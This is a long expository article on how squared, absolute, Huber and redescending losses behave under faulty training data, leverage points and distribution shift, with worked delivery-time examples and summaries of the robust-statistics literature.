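# Squared error, absolute error and robust losses when deployment differs from training

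## What do squared and absolute error reward, and where can unusual inputs enter?

A loss function scores how far a model's prediction is from what actually happened. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average score over a set of past examples. For predicting a quantity, such as a temperature or a price, the two oldest loss functions are absolute error and squared error. Roger Joseph Boscovich proposed fitting lines by absolute error in 1757, about half a century before least squares, the method built on squared error, appeared in print. Both are still in everyday use, but they differ in how much one large error counts relative to many small ones. The difference is largest when a few examples are unlike the rest.

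### The losses and their targets

Write y for the observed value and ŷ for the prediction. The residual is r = y − ŷ. Over n examples, mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

MAE = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Doubling a residual doubles its absolute error and quadruples its squared error. Lall and Boyd point out in their Stanford lecture slides, *Non-Quadratic Losses*, that squaring a small number makes it smaller, so squared error penalizes small residuals less than absolute error does and large ones more.

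If a model must predict the same number, c, for every example, the mean of the targets yᵢ minimises the average squared error. The derivative of this average with respect to c is −(2/n) Σ (yᵢ − c), which is zero when the positive and negative residuals cancel. They cancel when c is the mean, and the second derivative is 2, so the mean is the minimum.

Absolute error has no derivative at the data points, but we can find its minimum by counting. If c moves up by a small step that crosses no observation, the distance to every observation below c grows by the step, and the distance to every observation above c shrinks by the same amount. The total therefore falls while more observations lie above c than below it, and rises once more lie below, so the median minimizes it. (With an even number of examples, any value between the middle two does equally well.) Lall and Boyd use a tilted version of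 absolute error, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates or the reverse. The same counting shows that the minimum is then some other quantile, a value with a chosen share of the outcomes below it.

Suppose five deliveries take 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 minutes, so the mean and median are both 12. If the last delivery takes 114 minutes instead, the extra 100 minutes raises the mean by 20, to 32, which is longer than four of the five deliveries took. The median stays at 12 because 114 is still just one observation above the middle. For the altered data, predicting 12 gives an MSE of 2,082, nearly all of it from the one long delivery, while predicting 32 lowers the MSE to 1,682. But predicting 12 gives the lower MAE, 21.2 compared with 32.8.

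Huber loss sits between the two. In the form given by Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, with a threshold a that the user sets, it is

h(r) = ½r² if |r| ≤ a

h(r) = a|r| − ½a² if |r| > a

The slope of this function is the residual, limited to the range −a to a. With a = 3, the residuals of the four ordinary deliveries sum to 46 − 4c and the long delivery contributes its capped value of 3, so the total is zero at c = 12.25. Making the long delivery even longer does not change this value of c.

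| Loss | Best constant if the last time is 14 | If it is 114 | If it is 1,014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 12 | 32 | 212 |
| Huber loss, a = 3 | 12 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| Absolute error | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Taggart calls the best constant under Huber loss the Huber mean. It approaches the median as the parameter a shrinks to zero and the ordinary mean as a grows. A loss is called robust if a few extreme residuals have limited effect on the fit. Whether the effect stays limited depends on how many examples are faulty and which part of each example is faulty.

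*Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland*, a textbook on neural networks (Scardapane, 2024), also shows that minimising squared error is equivalent to assuming that outcomes follow a normal distribution of fixed width around the prediction, then choosing the model that makes the recorded data most probable. Absolute error corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and thicker tails. Under the normal assumption, a delivery 100 minutes off is so improbable that the best fit moves the prediction towards it, even though this makes the prediction worse for the other four.

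A real model gives different predictions for different inputs, and the same reasoning applies to each input separately. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a model trained with squared error predicts the average outcome among cases that share an input, and one trained with absolute error predicts the median.

### Skewed outcomes without any faulty data

When outcomes are skewed, with a long tail on one side, the mean and the median differ even in clean data, and someone has to decide which one the forecast should estimate. Calling one method in the delivery example fragile and the other sturdy assumes that 12 is the right answer.

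Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, illustrated this with a simulated asset whose daily value is the square of a normally distributed variable. That variable's variance changes from day to day and averages 1 over the long run. One forecaster, the statistician, knows each day's variance and forecasts the true mean. Another, the pessimist, forecasts 0.05 every day, a twentieth of the long-run average. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lower average squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist has a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97.

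The simulation contains no corrupt data, and the statistician has made no mistake. The median of this distribution is only 0.455 times its mean, so reporting the mean increases absolute error. When Gneiting had a fully informed forecaster report the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86, well below both.

Gneiting argues that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the scoring function beforehand or name the feature of the distribution they want, such as its mean, and score with a function consistent for that feature. A scoring function is *consistent* for a feature if, whatever the outcome's distribution, no forecast has a lower expected score than the feature's true value. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

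Gneiting cites a 1971 result by Leonard Savage that, among losses that depend only on the residual, squared error is the only one consistent for the mean, under mild smoothness conditions and up to a constant factor. A robust loss computed from residuals gains stability by giving large residuals less weight, but its target therefore differs from the mean for at least some skewed distributions. For symmetric outcomes, the mean, the median and the Huber mean coincide, so in principle using a robust loss does not change the target.

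The M5 competition asked entrants to forecast 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, many of them for products that sell nothing on most days. Both the zeros and the occasional sales were valid data. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that absolute error would have given better scores to forecasts close to zero, since zero is near the median of such a series. The organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, which reflect the occasional sales that a median forecast leaves out, so they built their measure on squared error.

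### Training, judging and rewarding

People apply error scores to three different jobs, and what a squared or absolute error does depends on which job it has.

*Training* uses the score to adjust the parameters. It reduces the average loss over the recorded examples, but the goal is a low expected loss on new cases. Scardapane illustrates the gap with a look-up table that stores every training example and returns a default value for everything else. Its training loss is as low as possible, but it is useless. A training loss must also have a usable slope, because gradient descent adjusts the parameters by following the slope downhill. The share of correct yes-or-no answers stays flat under almost any small change of the parameters, so gradient descent needs a smoother substitute.

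In *judging*, the score compares finished predictions and does not change the model. Developers usually compute it on a test set, examples they held back from training. The scoring function need not match the training loss, but a model trained on squared error and judged on absolute error will score poorly on skewed data, for the same reason the statistician did. The scoring function should reflect how much different errors matter to the people who use the predictions. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart works, chose its scoring function for daily maximum temperatures this way. Its staff preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also preferred a 9°C error followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8°C and 4°C, because they thought a 9°C miss does little more damage to the Bureau's reputation than an 8°C one. Mean absolute error violates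 the first preference, since it gives the five small errors a score of 1 and the alternative 0.8, and lower is better. Mean squared error narrowly violates the second, giving the preferred pair 40.5 and the other pair 40. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C respects both preferences, and the Bureau adopted it.

*Rewarding* scores what a system does. Gneiting's decision-theoretic framework can accommodate this, because its loss L(a, o) is the monetary or social cost when a decision maker takes action a and outcome o follows. A reward is this loss with the sign reversed, and a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. There may be no recorded right answer, and so no residual in the ordinary sense. If a dispatch system loses reward in proportion to lateness, ten deliveries that are each 2 minutes late incur the same total penalty as one that is 20 minutes late. If the penalty is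 squared, the single long delay is penalised ten times as much (400 against 40), and a policy that maximises reward will accept many short delays to avoid it. Squaring here expresses a preference about outcomes, which doesn't depend on whether the data contain typing errors.

Unlike a model that minimizes a training loss on a fixed table of past deliveries, a dispatch policy acting for rewards can change which deliveries take place, for example by declining distant addresses. Scardapane describes a milder form of this in recommender systems, where users react to the suggestions and so alter the data on which the system's performance depends.

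### When the data in use differ from the training data

Standard training theory assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Scardapane's example is a program that recognises car models: photographs taken in Italy may serve well in Rome or Milan and badly in Tokyo. Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) defines it as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and separates two forms. Under covariate shift the inputs change while the relation between input and outcome stays the same:

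p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x)

Under concept shift, the inputs keep their distribution but their relation to the target changes. For example, a delivery firm's old routes may take longer after a bridge closes. The firm would face covariate shift if it took on more distant customers.

*Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits the notion of covariate shift to Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The standard correction, named in the title of his paper *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), multiplies each training example's loss by p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that inputs more common in use than in training count for more. According to *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026), the plain training average is a biased estimate of the loss in use, and this weighting removes the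 bias.

Suppose short trips take 10 minutes and long trips take 30, and that 90% of trips are short in training but only 50% are short in use. A model limited to one number predicts 12 under squared error, although the best value in use is 20. Weighting short trips by 5/9 and long trips by 5 raises the prediction to 20. A model that takes distance as an input predicts 10 and 30 correctly in both periods and needs no weights. Switching to absolute error would make the one-number model worse, because it would then predict the training median, which is 10. Robustness to extreme outcomes and correction for a shift in inputs are separate problems, and research has only begun to treat them together. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (2026) studies Huber and quantile regression under covariate shift, and notes that most theory for deep networks of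 this type still assumes identical training and test distributions.

The weights can increase the influence of long trips only if the training data contain some.

### Three cases under the word "outlier"

Lall and Boyd describe outliers as data points that are "way off" or just wrong, such as transcription errors and misplaced decimal points. Scardapane likewise uses the word for badly mislabelled points. By contrast, *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) defines an outlier as an improbable but genuine draw from the normal data, an anomaly as a draw from some other distribution, and a novelty as a draw from a new region that the training data lacked. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) finds partial agreement on these distinctions. When choosing a loss, they matter less than whether the recorded value is correct and whether the example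 was present during training.

If a clerk types 114 for a delivery that took 14 minutes, the faulty training example raises the average from 12 minutes to 32. Any movement from 12 towards 32 makes the prediction worse, so a robust loss helps here.

The 114-minute delivery may be a rare but valid training example, delayed by a flooded road. If such floods affect one delivery in five, 32 minutes is the correct average, and a firm that uses the median to budget drivers' hours will budget far too few. The median, 12 minutes, is still the better answer for a customer who asks how long a delivery usually takes. Robust losses can lead to large errors when later use depends on the rare examples.

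The typing error and the flood produce the same number, the same residual and the same loss, so no formula that depends only on the residual can tell them apart. Lall and Boyd list a simple cleaning procedure among the standard methods, which fits a model, removes the points with large errors and fits again. It can't tell them apart either. Doing so requires outside information, such as the driver's log.

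An unusual input can first appear in deployment, as when the firm trains its model on city addresses and then accepts an order from an island that requires a ferry. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers between rare conditions, which are under-represented in the training data, and new classes of object and severe sensor failures, which can appear at runtime.

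In training, neither squared nor absolute error gives any weight to the third case, the island order, unless someone retrains the model on it. The parameters were fixed before the order arrived, so the error on it cannot change them. The choice of loss still affects the prediction indirectly, because it helped determine the parameters and therefore how the model extrapolates. Once the delivery time is known, an evaluation score can include the order, and under squared error that one order may dominate the month's result without changing the model's next prediction. If the firm adds the order to its records and retrains, it becomes a training example like any other, whether correctly recorded or not, and the loss then determines how much it counts.

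## How far can a few faulty training examples move a model?

In the delivery example, one mistyped time raised the mean by 20 minutes but did not change the median. Two measures extend this comparison to any estimate. The influence function describes how a very small share of bad data affects the estimate, depending on where the bad values lie. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can make the estimate arbitrarily wrong.

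### The influence function

Let F be the distribution of the data and T(F) an estimate computed from it, such as the mean. Replace a small share ε of the data with observations that all equal x. The influence function is the resulting change in the estimate, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero:

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here δₓ is the distribution with all its probability at x. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the function in 1968 and explained in *Robust Estimation* (1973) that it roughly measures how one more observation at x changes the estimate.

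Altering the data changes the mean from μ to (1 − ε)μ + εx, a shift of ε(x − μ). Dividing by ε gives the influence function, x − μ, whose size grows without limit as x moves away from μ.

For the median, m, suppose the new observations lie above it. The median of the altered data, m′, must have half of all the data below it. Only original observations lie there, so (1 − ε)F(m′) = ½, where F(m′) is the share of the original data below m′. For small ε this makes F(m′) about ½ + ε/2. Near the median, F rises at a rate equal to the density there, f(m), so the median moves up by about ε/(2f(m)). New observations below the median push it down by the same amount. Therefore

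IF(x) = 1/(2f(m)) if x > m

IF(x) = −1/(2f(m)) if x < m

and the distance from x to the median makes no difference.

Under a normal distribution, 1/(2f(m)) is 1.25 standard deviations, where f(m) is the density at the median m. If 1% of the data lie ten standard deviations above the centre, the mean moves up by 0.1 standard deviations and the median by about 0.013. If the same 1% lie a thousand standard deviations out, the mean moves by 10 and the median still by about 0.013. But the median can move a long way when f(m) is small. If half of a firm's trips take about 10 minutes and the other half about 30, a few extra observations on one side can move the median from one group to the other.

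The statistician John Tukey later devised a version for actual samples, which Huber describes in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics* (2002). It adds one observation to the sample and multiplies the change in the estimate by the new sample size. Adding a sixth delivery of 114 minutes raises the mean from 12 to 29 and the median from 12 to 12.5. If the sixth delivery takes 1,014 minutes instead, the mean rises to 179 and the median is still 12.5.

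### The breakdown point

A single faulty observation out of n can move the mean by any amount, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as the sample grows. If two of the five delivery times are arbitrarily wrong, the median still lies between the smallest and largest of the three correct times. A third error makes the wrong values the majority, and the median can then be anything, so its breakdown point in large samples is one half. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the observations at each end and averages the rest, has a breakdown point equal to that share.

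An estimate that has not broken down can still have a large error. If 40% of otherwise normal data sit at one far extreme, the median is 0.97 standard deviations from the true centre. If 10% do, it is 0.14 standard deviations away. Collecting more data of the same quality does not remove this bias.

Hampel gathered figures on how much bad data to expect. A spot check of medical records in one clinic found 8–12% gross errors, while 5% of seismogram readings were certainly wrong and another 2% were suspect. He concluded that 5–10% wrong values were the rule. These figures are more than fifty years old and come from hand-recorded data, but they show why a breakdown point near zero worried statisticians. However, protection against bad data reduces accuracy on good data, and Huber considered uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of one below 5%.

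### What the median costs on clean data

The usual measure of this cost is efficiency, the ratio of two estimates' variances in large samples. In such samples an estimate's variance is approximately the average of its squared influence function, divided by n. For the mean this gives σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the data. For the median, whose squared influence is the same at every x, it gives

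1/(4f(m)²n)

A normal distribution has density 1/(σ√(2π)) at its centre, so the median's variance is πσ²/(2n). The mean's variance is 2/π of that, or about 64%, so the median of 157 normal observations is about as precise as the mean of 100.

Under a Laplace distribution the order reverses. With scale α, the data have variance 2α² and the density at the centre is 1/(2α). The mean has variance 2α²/n and the median α²/n, so the mean is half as efficient and needs 200 observations to match the median of 100. As noted earlier, each loss corresponds to an assumed distribution of errors, and an estimate does best when the errors follow that distribution. For much of the twentieth century, it was an open question how far the errors could depart from it before the choice of loss mattered.

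### Tukey's samples and Huber's compromise

In an early dispute about this, the astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher disagreed over how to measure the spread of a set of errors. Eddington favoured the mean absolute deviation in a 1914 book. In a 1920 paper, Fisher stressed that for strictly normal data it is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, and Kafadar writes in *John Tukey and Robustness* (2003) that the superiority of the standard deviation then seemed settled. Tukey reopened the matter in 1960. His colleague Charles Winsor had taught him to distrust extreme values, a subject on which other statisticians disagreed sharply, and Tukey wanted facts that might calm the argument.

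Tukey mixed normal data with a small share of observations from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. He found that the mean absolute deviation became a better measure of spread than the standard deviation once that share reached 0.8%. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, recalculated the figure as 0.175%, or fewer than two observations in a thousand. Such a small share matters because the variance of the standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the data. For a distribution three times as wide, the average fourth power is 81 times as large, so 0.175% of such observations raise the average fourth power of the whole dataset by 14%.

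Tukey pointed out that a sample with so little contamination is virtually indistinguishable from a normal one. According to Hampel, Fisher was the only statistician Tukey asked who expected a large effect. Stigler (2010) notes that citing Tukey's 1960 paper became almost a requirement for writers on robustness, largely because of this one example. It shows that a method such as squared error can be the best possible under one assumption and a poor choice under another, even when the two look the same in the data.

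Peter Huber turned the example into a theory in 1964. In his model, the errors have the distribution

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH

where Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is a known share of contamination, and H is unknown. For the main result H can be any symmetric distribution, however wide. Huber looked for the estimate whose variance is smallest in the worst case over all such H. The answer minimises the loss that now has his name, with a threshold k. (The worst case for this estimate is a distribution that is normal in the middle and has the exponential tails of a Laplace distribution.) The total probability of that distribution must be 1, which links the threshold to the share of contamination:

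2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε)

where φ is the standard normal density. The threshold falls from infinity (the mean) with no contamination towards zero (the median) as ε approaches 1.

The usual setting is k = 1.345 standard deviations, which the formula gives for about 6% contamination. People usually choose it because it is 95% efficient on clean data. The influence function of Huber's estimate is the residual, limited to ±k, divided by the share of the data within k of the centre. At k = 1.345 that share is 0.821 and the average squared value of the limited residual is 0.710, so the variance is 0.710/0.821², or 1.05 times that of the mean.

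The table gives the variance of each estimate multiplied by n, when the uncontaminated data have a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate | Clean normal data | 10% from a normal three times as wide | 10% symmetric outliers of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.80 | Unlimited |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.80 | At most 1.94 |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 1.05 | 1.30 | At most 1.50 |

Huber's estimate increases variance by 5% on clean data but removes most of the damage in the other columns. These results assume that the faulty values are symmetric. If they all lie on one side, they also cause a bias. Huber showed that the median has the smallest worst-case bias.

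The threshold is a multiple of the standard deviation of the good data, which also has to be estimated. The five delivery times with the typing error have a standard deviation of 41 minutes, almost all of it due to the error. Multiplying by 1.345 gives a threshold of 55 minutes and a Huber estimate of about 25, not much better than the mean of 32. A safer estimate of the standard deviation is the median distance from the median, here 1 minute, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation under a normal distribution. The threshold is then 2 minutes and the Huber estimate is 12.

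Hampel compared the methods on a small real data set from 1905, which records how much more sleep ten patients got with one drug than with another. Textbooks had reprinted these numbers for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6. The mean is 1.58, the median 1.30, and a variant of Huber's estimate 1.38. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. A trimmed mean that drops 20% at each end gives an interval about half as long, from 0.87 to 1.79.

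### When the input is extreme

So far each estimate has been a single number. A model that uses inputs can go wrong in another way, as a regression with one parameter shows. A line through the origin, ŷ = bx, fitted to the nine points (x, x) for x = 1 to 9, has slope 1 and passes through all of them.

Suppose a model fits a line through the origin to nine points, with x running from 1 to 9 and y equal to x. Under squared error the best slope is Σxy/Σx², which is 285/285 = 1. If someone records the outcome at x = 5 as 500 instead of 5, the numerator rises to 2,760 and the slope to about 9.7, so the model predicts 87 at x = 9, where the observed value is 9. Under absolute error the best slope is still 1.

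Restoring that outcome and adding a point at (100, 0) lowers the squared-error slope to 285/10,285, or about 0.03, and the absolute-error slope to exactly 0. Absolute error therefore does slightly worse than squared error here.

A small rearrangement explains both results. For positive x, the total absolute error is

Σ |y − bx| = Σ x · |y/x − b|

The right-hand side is a sum of distances from b to the ratios y/x, each weighted by x. The counting argument for the ordinary median still applies, but each ratio counts x times, so the best b is the weighted median of the ratios. In the first case, eight ratios equal 1 and have a combined weight of 40, while the faulty ratio is 100 and has a weight of 5. The weighted median is 1, and it would still be 1 if the faulty outcome were five million. In the second case, the nine good ratios have a combined weight of 45. The new point has a ratio of 0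 and a weight of 100, which is more than half the total, so the weighted median is 0.

Absolute error therefore limits the pull of extreme outcomes but not of extreme inputs. If the added point had been at (44, 0), its weight would have been less than 45 and the slope would have stayed at 1. A point with an input above 45 determines the fit alone. Statisticians call an example whose input lies far from the others a leverage point. Because a single leverage point can control the slope, absolute-error regression has as low a breakdown point as least squares when inputs can be faulty.

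Huber loss has the same problem. With a threshold of 1, it gives a slope of 1.02 in the first case and 0.0045 in the second. Each example's contribution to the gradient for the slope is its input multiplied by the derivative of the loss at its residual, and the threshold limits only the derivative. Hampel noted in 1973 that limits on residuals would not suffice if they ignored position. Every convex loss that depends only on the residuals has this problem.

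Deleting the worst-fitting points, a simple cleaning procedure that Lall and Boyd list, makes matters worse here. When the least-squares fit includes (100, 0), the line passes close to that point, leaving a residual of only −2.8. The good point at x = 9 has a residual of 8.8, so the procedure would delete it first.

### Remedies for leverage points, and what they cost

One remedy is a redescending loss, which stops growing once the residual is large enough. The name describes a residual's pull on the fit, which rises at first and then falls back to zero. In Hampel's version, the pull follows straight lines as it rises with the residual, stays level, then declines gradually to zero. Tukey's biweight is a smooth curve of the same general kind, although Huber thought it declined too steeply. The simplest case is the truncated squared loss, min(r², c²), which is constant for residuals larger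 than c in magnitude.

With c = 1 and the point (100, 0) in the data, a slope of 1 gives a total truncated loss of 1, all from the faulty point. A slope near 0 gives a total of about 9. The correct slope of 1 therefore has the lowest loss, but an algorithm may not find it. The loss has another local minimum at a slope of about 0.0001, and a downhill search that starts from the absolute-error answer, 0, stops there. A search with small steps that starts from the least-squares slope, 0.03, reaches 1. Squared, absolute and Huber loss are convex in a linear model, so any local minimum is also a global one. With a redescending loss, the result can depend on the starting point, which statisticians often take from another robust method.

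An abrupt cut-off also handles borderline observations poorly. Hampel reports on simulations at Princeton that compared hard rejection rules with losses that reduce an observation's pull gradually. The two did about equally well when the bad values were far from the rest. But when the errors had only somewhat thicker tails than a normal distribution, the hard rules did considerably worse, because they had to classify many borderline observations as entirely good or entirely bad.

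Least trimmed squares minimises the sum of only the h smallest squared residuals. If h = 9 in the example, it leaves out (100, 0) and fits a slope of exactly 1. The exact solution requires a search over subsets of the data. With ten points and one to leave out there are ten subsets, but with a hundred points and 25 to leave out there are about 2.4 × 10²³, so practical algorithms try many starting subsets and may miss the best. The method can also discard many good observations, and if it leaves out half the data to obtain the highest breakdown point, its efficiency on clean normal data is only about 7%. A common compromise starts with a fit that has a high breakdown point, then refines it with a redescending loss that keeps more of the data.

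The third option is to give far inputs less weight. Dividing each absolute error in the example by its x cancels the weights in the weighted median, leaving the ordinary median of ten ratios. Nine of them are 1, so the slope is 1. The problem stays convex and needs no search over subsets. But this method reduces the weight of every far input, including correct ones, which can be the most informative examples in the data. If the added point had been at (100, 100) with the same random error as the others, it would have cut the standard error of the least-squares slope to a sixth. Hampel's example was a single astronomical observation from antiquity among many modern ones. Such a point may be physically impossible or the most important one available, and we can't tell which from its position alone.

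### Training neural networks with faulty examples

In a neural network, an example's pull on the parameters is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, multiplied by how strongly the prediction responds to each parameter for that input. A robust loss limits the first factor, while gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, limits the product. The second factor changes during training, so an input with little leverage at the start may have more later.

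Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, adapted redescending losses to this setting. They pass any ordinary per-example loss f through a function σ that is nearly the identity when f is small and flattens out when f is large. Training on σ(f) is equivalent to training on weighted losses, where each example's weight is the slope σ′(f). For a truncated σ, the weight is 1 below a threshold c and 0 above it. For the Geman–McClure function, the weight is 1/(1 + f/c)², so an example with loss c has weight 1/4 and one with loss 9c has weight 1/100.

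Their algorithm alternates between computing the weights from the current losses and updating the parameters using those weights. Every few rounds it resets c so that the average weight equals a chosen constant, which should be close to the share of good examples. The user no longer has to guess a threshold, but must have some idea of how much of the data is faulty.

In their first experiment, Talak and colleagues used linear regression on 1,000 examples and added large random errors with an average of zero to between 0% and 90% of the outcomes. Stochastic gradient descent on squared error, with one example per update, did not converge, and the weighted versions came closer to the correct answer. But ordinary gradient descent on the same squared error, which uses all the examples at each step, reached the correct answer without weights. The random errors cancelled in the full average, but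 one-sided typing errors would not. Here the weights mainly reduced the noise in single-example updates. The inputs all lay between 0 and 1, so the experiment did not test extreme leverage points.

For the second, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing up to 90% of the labels at random. The base loss was cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. This loss has no upper limit, so a confident prediction that contradicts a wrong label produces a very large loss. The weighted versions classified test images more accurately than plain stochastic gradient descent.

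The third experiment used Nerfacto, a system that learns a three-dimensional scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. The researchers added noise to the camera rays of randomly selected pixels. With 80% of the pixels affected, the standard training method, Adam, did not recover a reasonable image, while the truncated loss produced a visually good one. The truncated loss still performed well at 90%. The two methods reached different minima of the training loss, and only Adam's shifted as the share of faulty pixels changed.

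Training can succeed with 80% or 90% faulty data without contradicting the 50% limit on breakdown points, because that limit covers arbitrary errors, including ones that all give the same wrong answer. Random errors are spread across different wrong answers. With ten classes and labels replaced at random, the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of image as long as fewer than 90% are wrong. If a labelling tool instead mistook every truck for a car, the wrong labels would be consistent, and a network could learn them as easily as the right ones.

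Talak and colleagues proved that, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, their weights enlarge the region from which training converges to a solution close to the one for clean data. They also looked for a breakdown point, but found it hard to relate convergence explicitly to the share of faulty examples. The weights depend only on the loss, so if a user sets the constant to 0.9 and the data contain no errors, the truncated version still leaves out the 10% of examples that the model currently fits worst.

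## When does a robust loss discard what deployment will need?

A robust loss protects against faulty examples, but it does harm if the examples it gives less weight to are valid and later become common. Suppose 5% of the outcomes in a training set are 100, the rest are 0, and all of them are correct. A model that can predict only one number predicts the median, 0, under absolute error and the mean, 5, under squared error. After deployment, the share of outcomes at 100 rises to 60%.

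| Prediction | MAE in training | MSE in training | MAE after the shift | MSE after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | 5 | 500 | 60 | 6,000 |
| 5 (mean) | 9.5 | 475 | 59 | 5,425 |

Predicting 0, the training median, ignores the rare outcomes, and its absolute error rises twelvefold after the shift. Predicting 5, the training mean, is hardly better, because squared error counts the rare outcomes only at their training share of one in twenty. The best constants after the shift are 100 for absolute error and 60 for squared error. If the 5% had been typing errors and every true outcome were 0, the median would have been exactly right and the mean always wrong by 5. In this example, training with squared error therefore gives worse predictions when the data are faulty and almost no protection against the shift.

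### When the new mix is known

Suppose the outcomes of 100 are delays on flooded roads, and a delivery firm knows that floods will soon affect 60% of its trips. Importance weighting, the correction for covariate shift described earlier, gives flooded trips a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12 and the others 0.40/0.95 ≈ 0.42. The weighted mean is 60 and the weighted median is 100, so each loss now gives the constant that minimizes that loss in deployment.

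The method rests on an identity that Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, use in their review of the field. For covariate shift it reads

E_use[loss] = E_train[loss × p_use(x)/p_train(x)]

Weighting the training examples works if every kind of input that occurs in use also occurs in training, and if the outcomes for a given input have not changed. If floods begin to cause delays of 200, the weighted answers are wrong too. Weighting also requires knowing or estimating how common each kind of input is in use relative to training, and large weights make the weighted estimate noisier. With weights of 12 and 0.42, a weighted mean of a thousand trips is about as precise as an equally weighted mean of 136.

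As in the earlier example with distance, a model that takes flooding as an input needs no weights. Shimodaira proved a general version of this in 2000. If the model family contains the true relation between inputs and outcomes, ordinary maximum likelihood is the best choice in large samples, and weighting only adds variance. Otherwise, the probability ratio is the best weight in large samples. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between no weighting and the full ratio, and Shimodaira derived a criterion for picking it. His result assumes correct training data. If a few training outcomes are faulty, even a correctly specified model can fail on inputs that were rare in training.

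### Why every convex loss can fail on a rare input

In *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression in which each outcome has a probability η of being faulty and all inputs are correct, so the faulty leverage points that caused absolute error to fail earlier cannot occur. They used data with only two input values to prove that convex losses can still fail.

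In a version of their construction, 99.95% of the inputs are 0.01 and 0.05% are −1. The true slope is 0, so correct outcomes are pure noise, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An adversary then replaces 10% of the outcomes at the common input with 100. With unlimited data, the least-squares slope for a line through the origin is

E[xy]/E[x²] = (0.9995 × 0.01 × 10)/(0.9995 × 0.0001 + 0.0005 × 1) = 167

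Absolute error does much better but still misses by 7. At a slope of 0, 55% of the common outcomes lie above the line and 45% below, because the faulty ones are all above. This imbalance of 10 percentage points pushes the slope up. Each rare example pulls 100 times as hard as a common one because its input is 100 times as large, but there are about 2,000 common examples for each rare one. Together, the rare examples can offset at most 5 points of the imbalance, so the slope rises until the imbalance at the common input has halved. The prediction there has to change by only 0.07, but because the input is 0.01, that requires a slope of 7.

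| Fit | Slope | MSE on correct data, training mix | MSE on correct data, half the inputs at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True line | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error | 7.0 | 1.03 | 25.3 |
| Huber loss, k = 1.345 | 9.1 | 1.05 | 42.3 |
| Squared error | 167 | 17.7 | 13,880 |

The average error barely shows that the line fitted with absolute error is wrong at the rare input. On the training data, faults included, the mean absolute error is 10.711 for the fitted line and 10.713 for the true one, so the wrong line looks slightly better. On a clean test set with the same mix of inputs, it would be 0.803 for the fitted line and 0.798 for the true one. A test set of 1,000 examples would have a 61% chance of not containing the rare input at all. But when that input makes up half of deployment, the fitted line's squared error is 25 times that of the true line.

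Importance weights would fix this if someone foresaw the new mix of inputs. They bring the absolute-error slope to about 0.001 and the least-squares slope to 0.1, because the outcomes at −1 are all correct. But the same weights would make a faulty outcome at −1 count 2,000 times as much as one at 0.01. Only about five of 10,000 training examples have the rare input, and changing one of those outcomes to 100 would move the weighted least-squares slope by 20. The weighted absolute-error fit would stay close to the other four outcomes. A robust loss is useful here for comparing outcomes at the same input, after the weights have set how much each input counts.

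The proof for general convex losses uses the same balancing argument. Let the common input be 1/R and the rare input be −1, where the rare input has a share of η/(10R).

1. The derivative of a convex loss never falls as the residual rises, so the faulty outcomes, which have the largest residuals, pull with the greatest force, H. (If the loss pulls harder on negative residuals, the adversary makes the faulty outcomes negative.) Together they push the slope up with a force of about ηH/R.
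2. The rare examples can push back with at most H times their share, or ηH/(10R), which is a tenth as much.
3. The correct outcomes at the common input must supply the rest, and they do so only as the prediction there moves away from 0. Because noise spreads out their residuals, their average pull changes by at most about 0.8H for each unit the prediction moves. The prediction must therefore move by about η.
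4. A change of η at an input of 1/R means a slope error of ηR, and so an error of ηR at the rare input. Squaring this and multiplying by the rare share gives η³R/10.

Chen and colleagues state the bound as η³R/40, where R is the ratio of the rare input's size to the common one's. The bound also covers asymmetric losses. The error grows with R, and more data does not reduce it.

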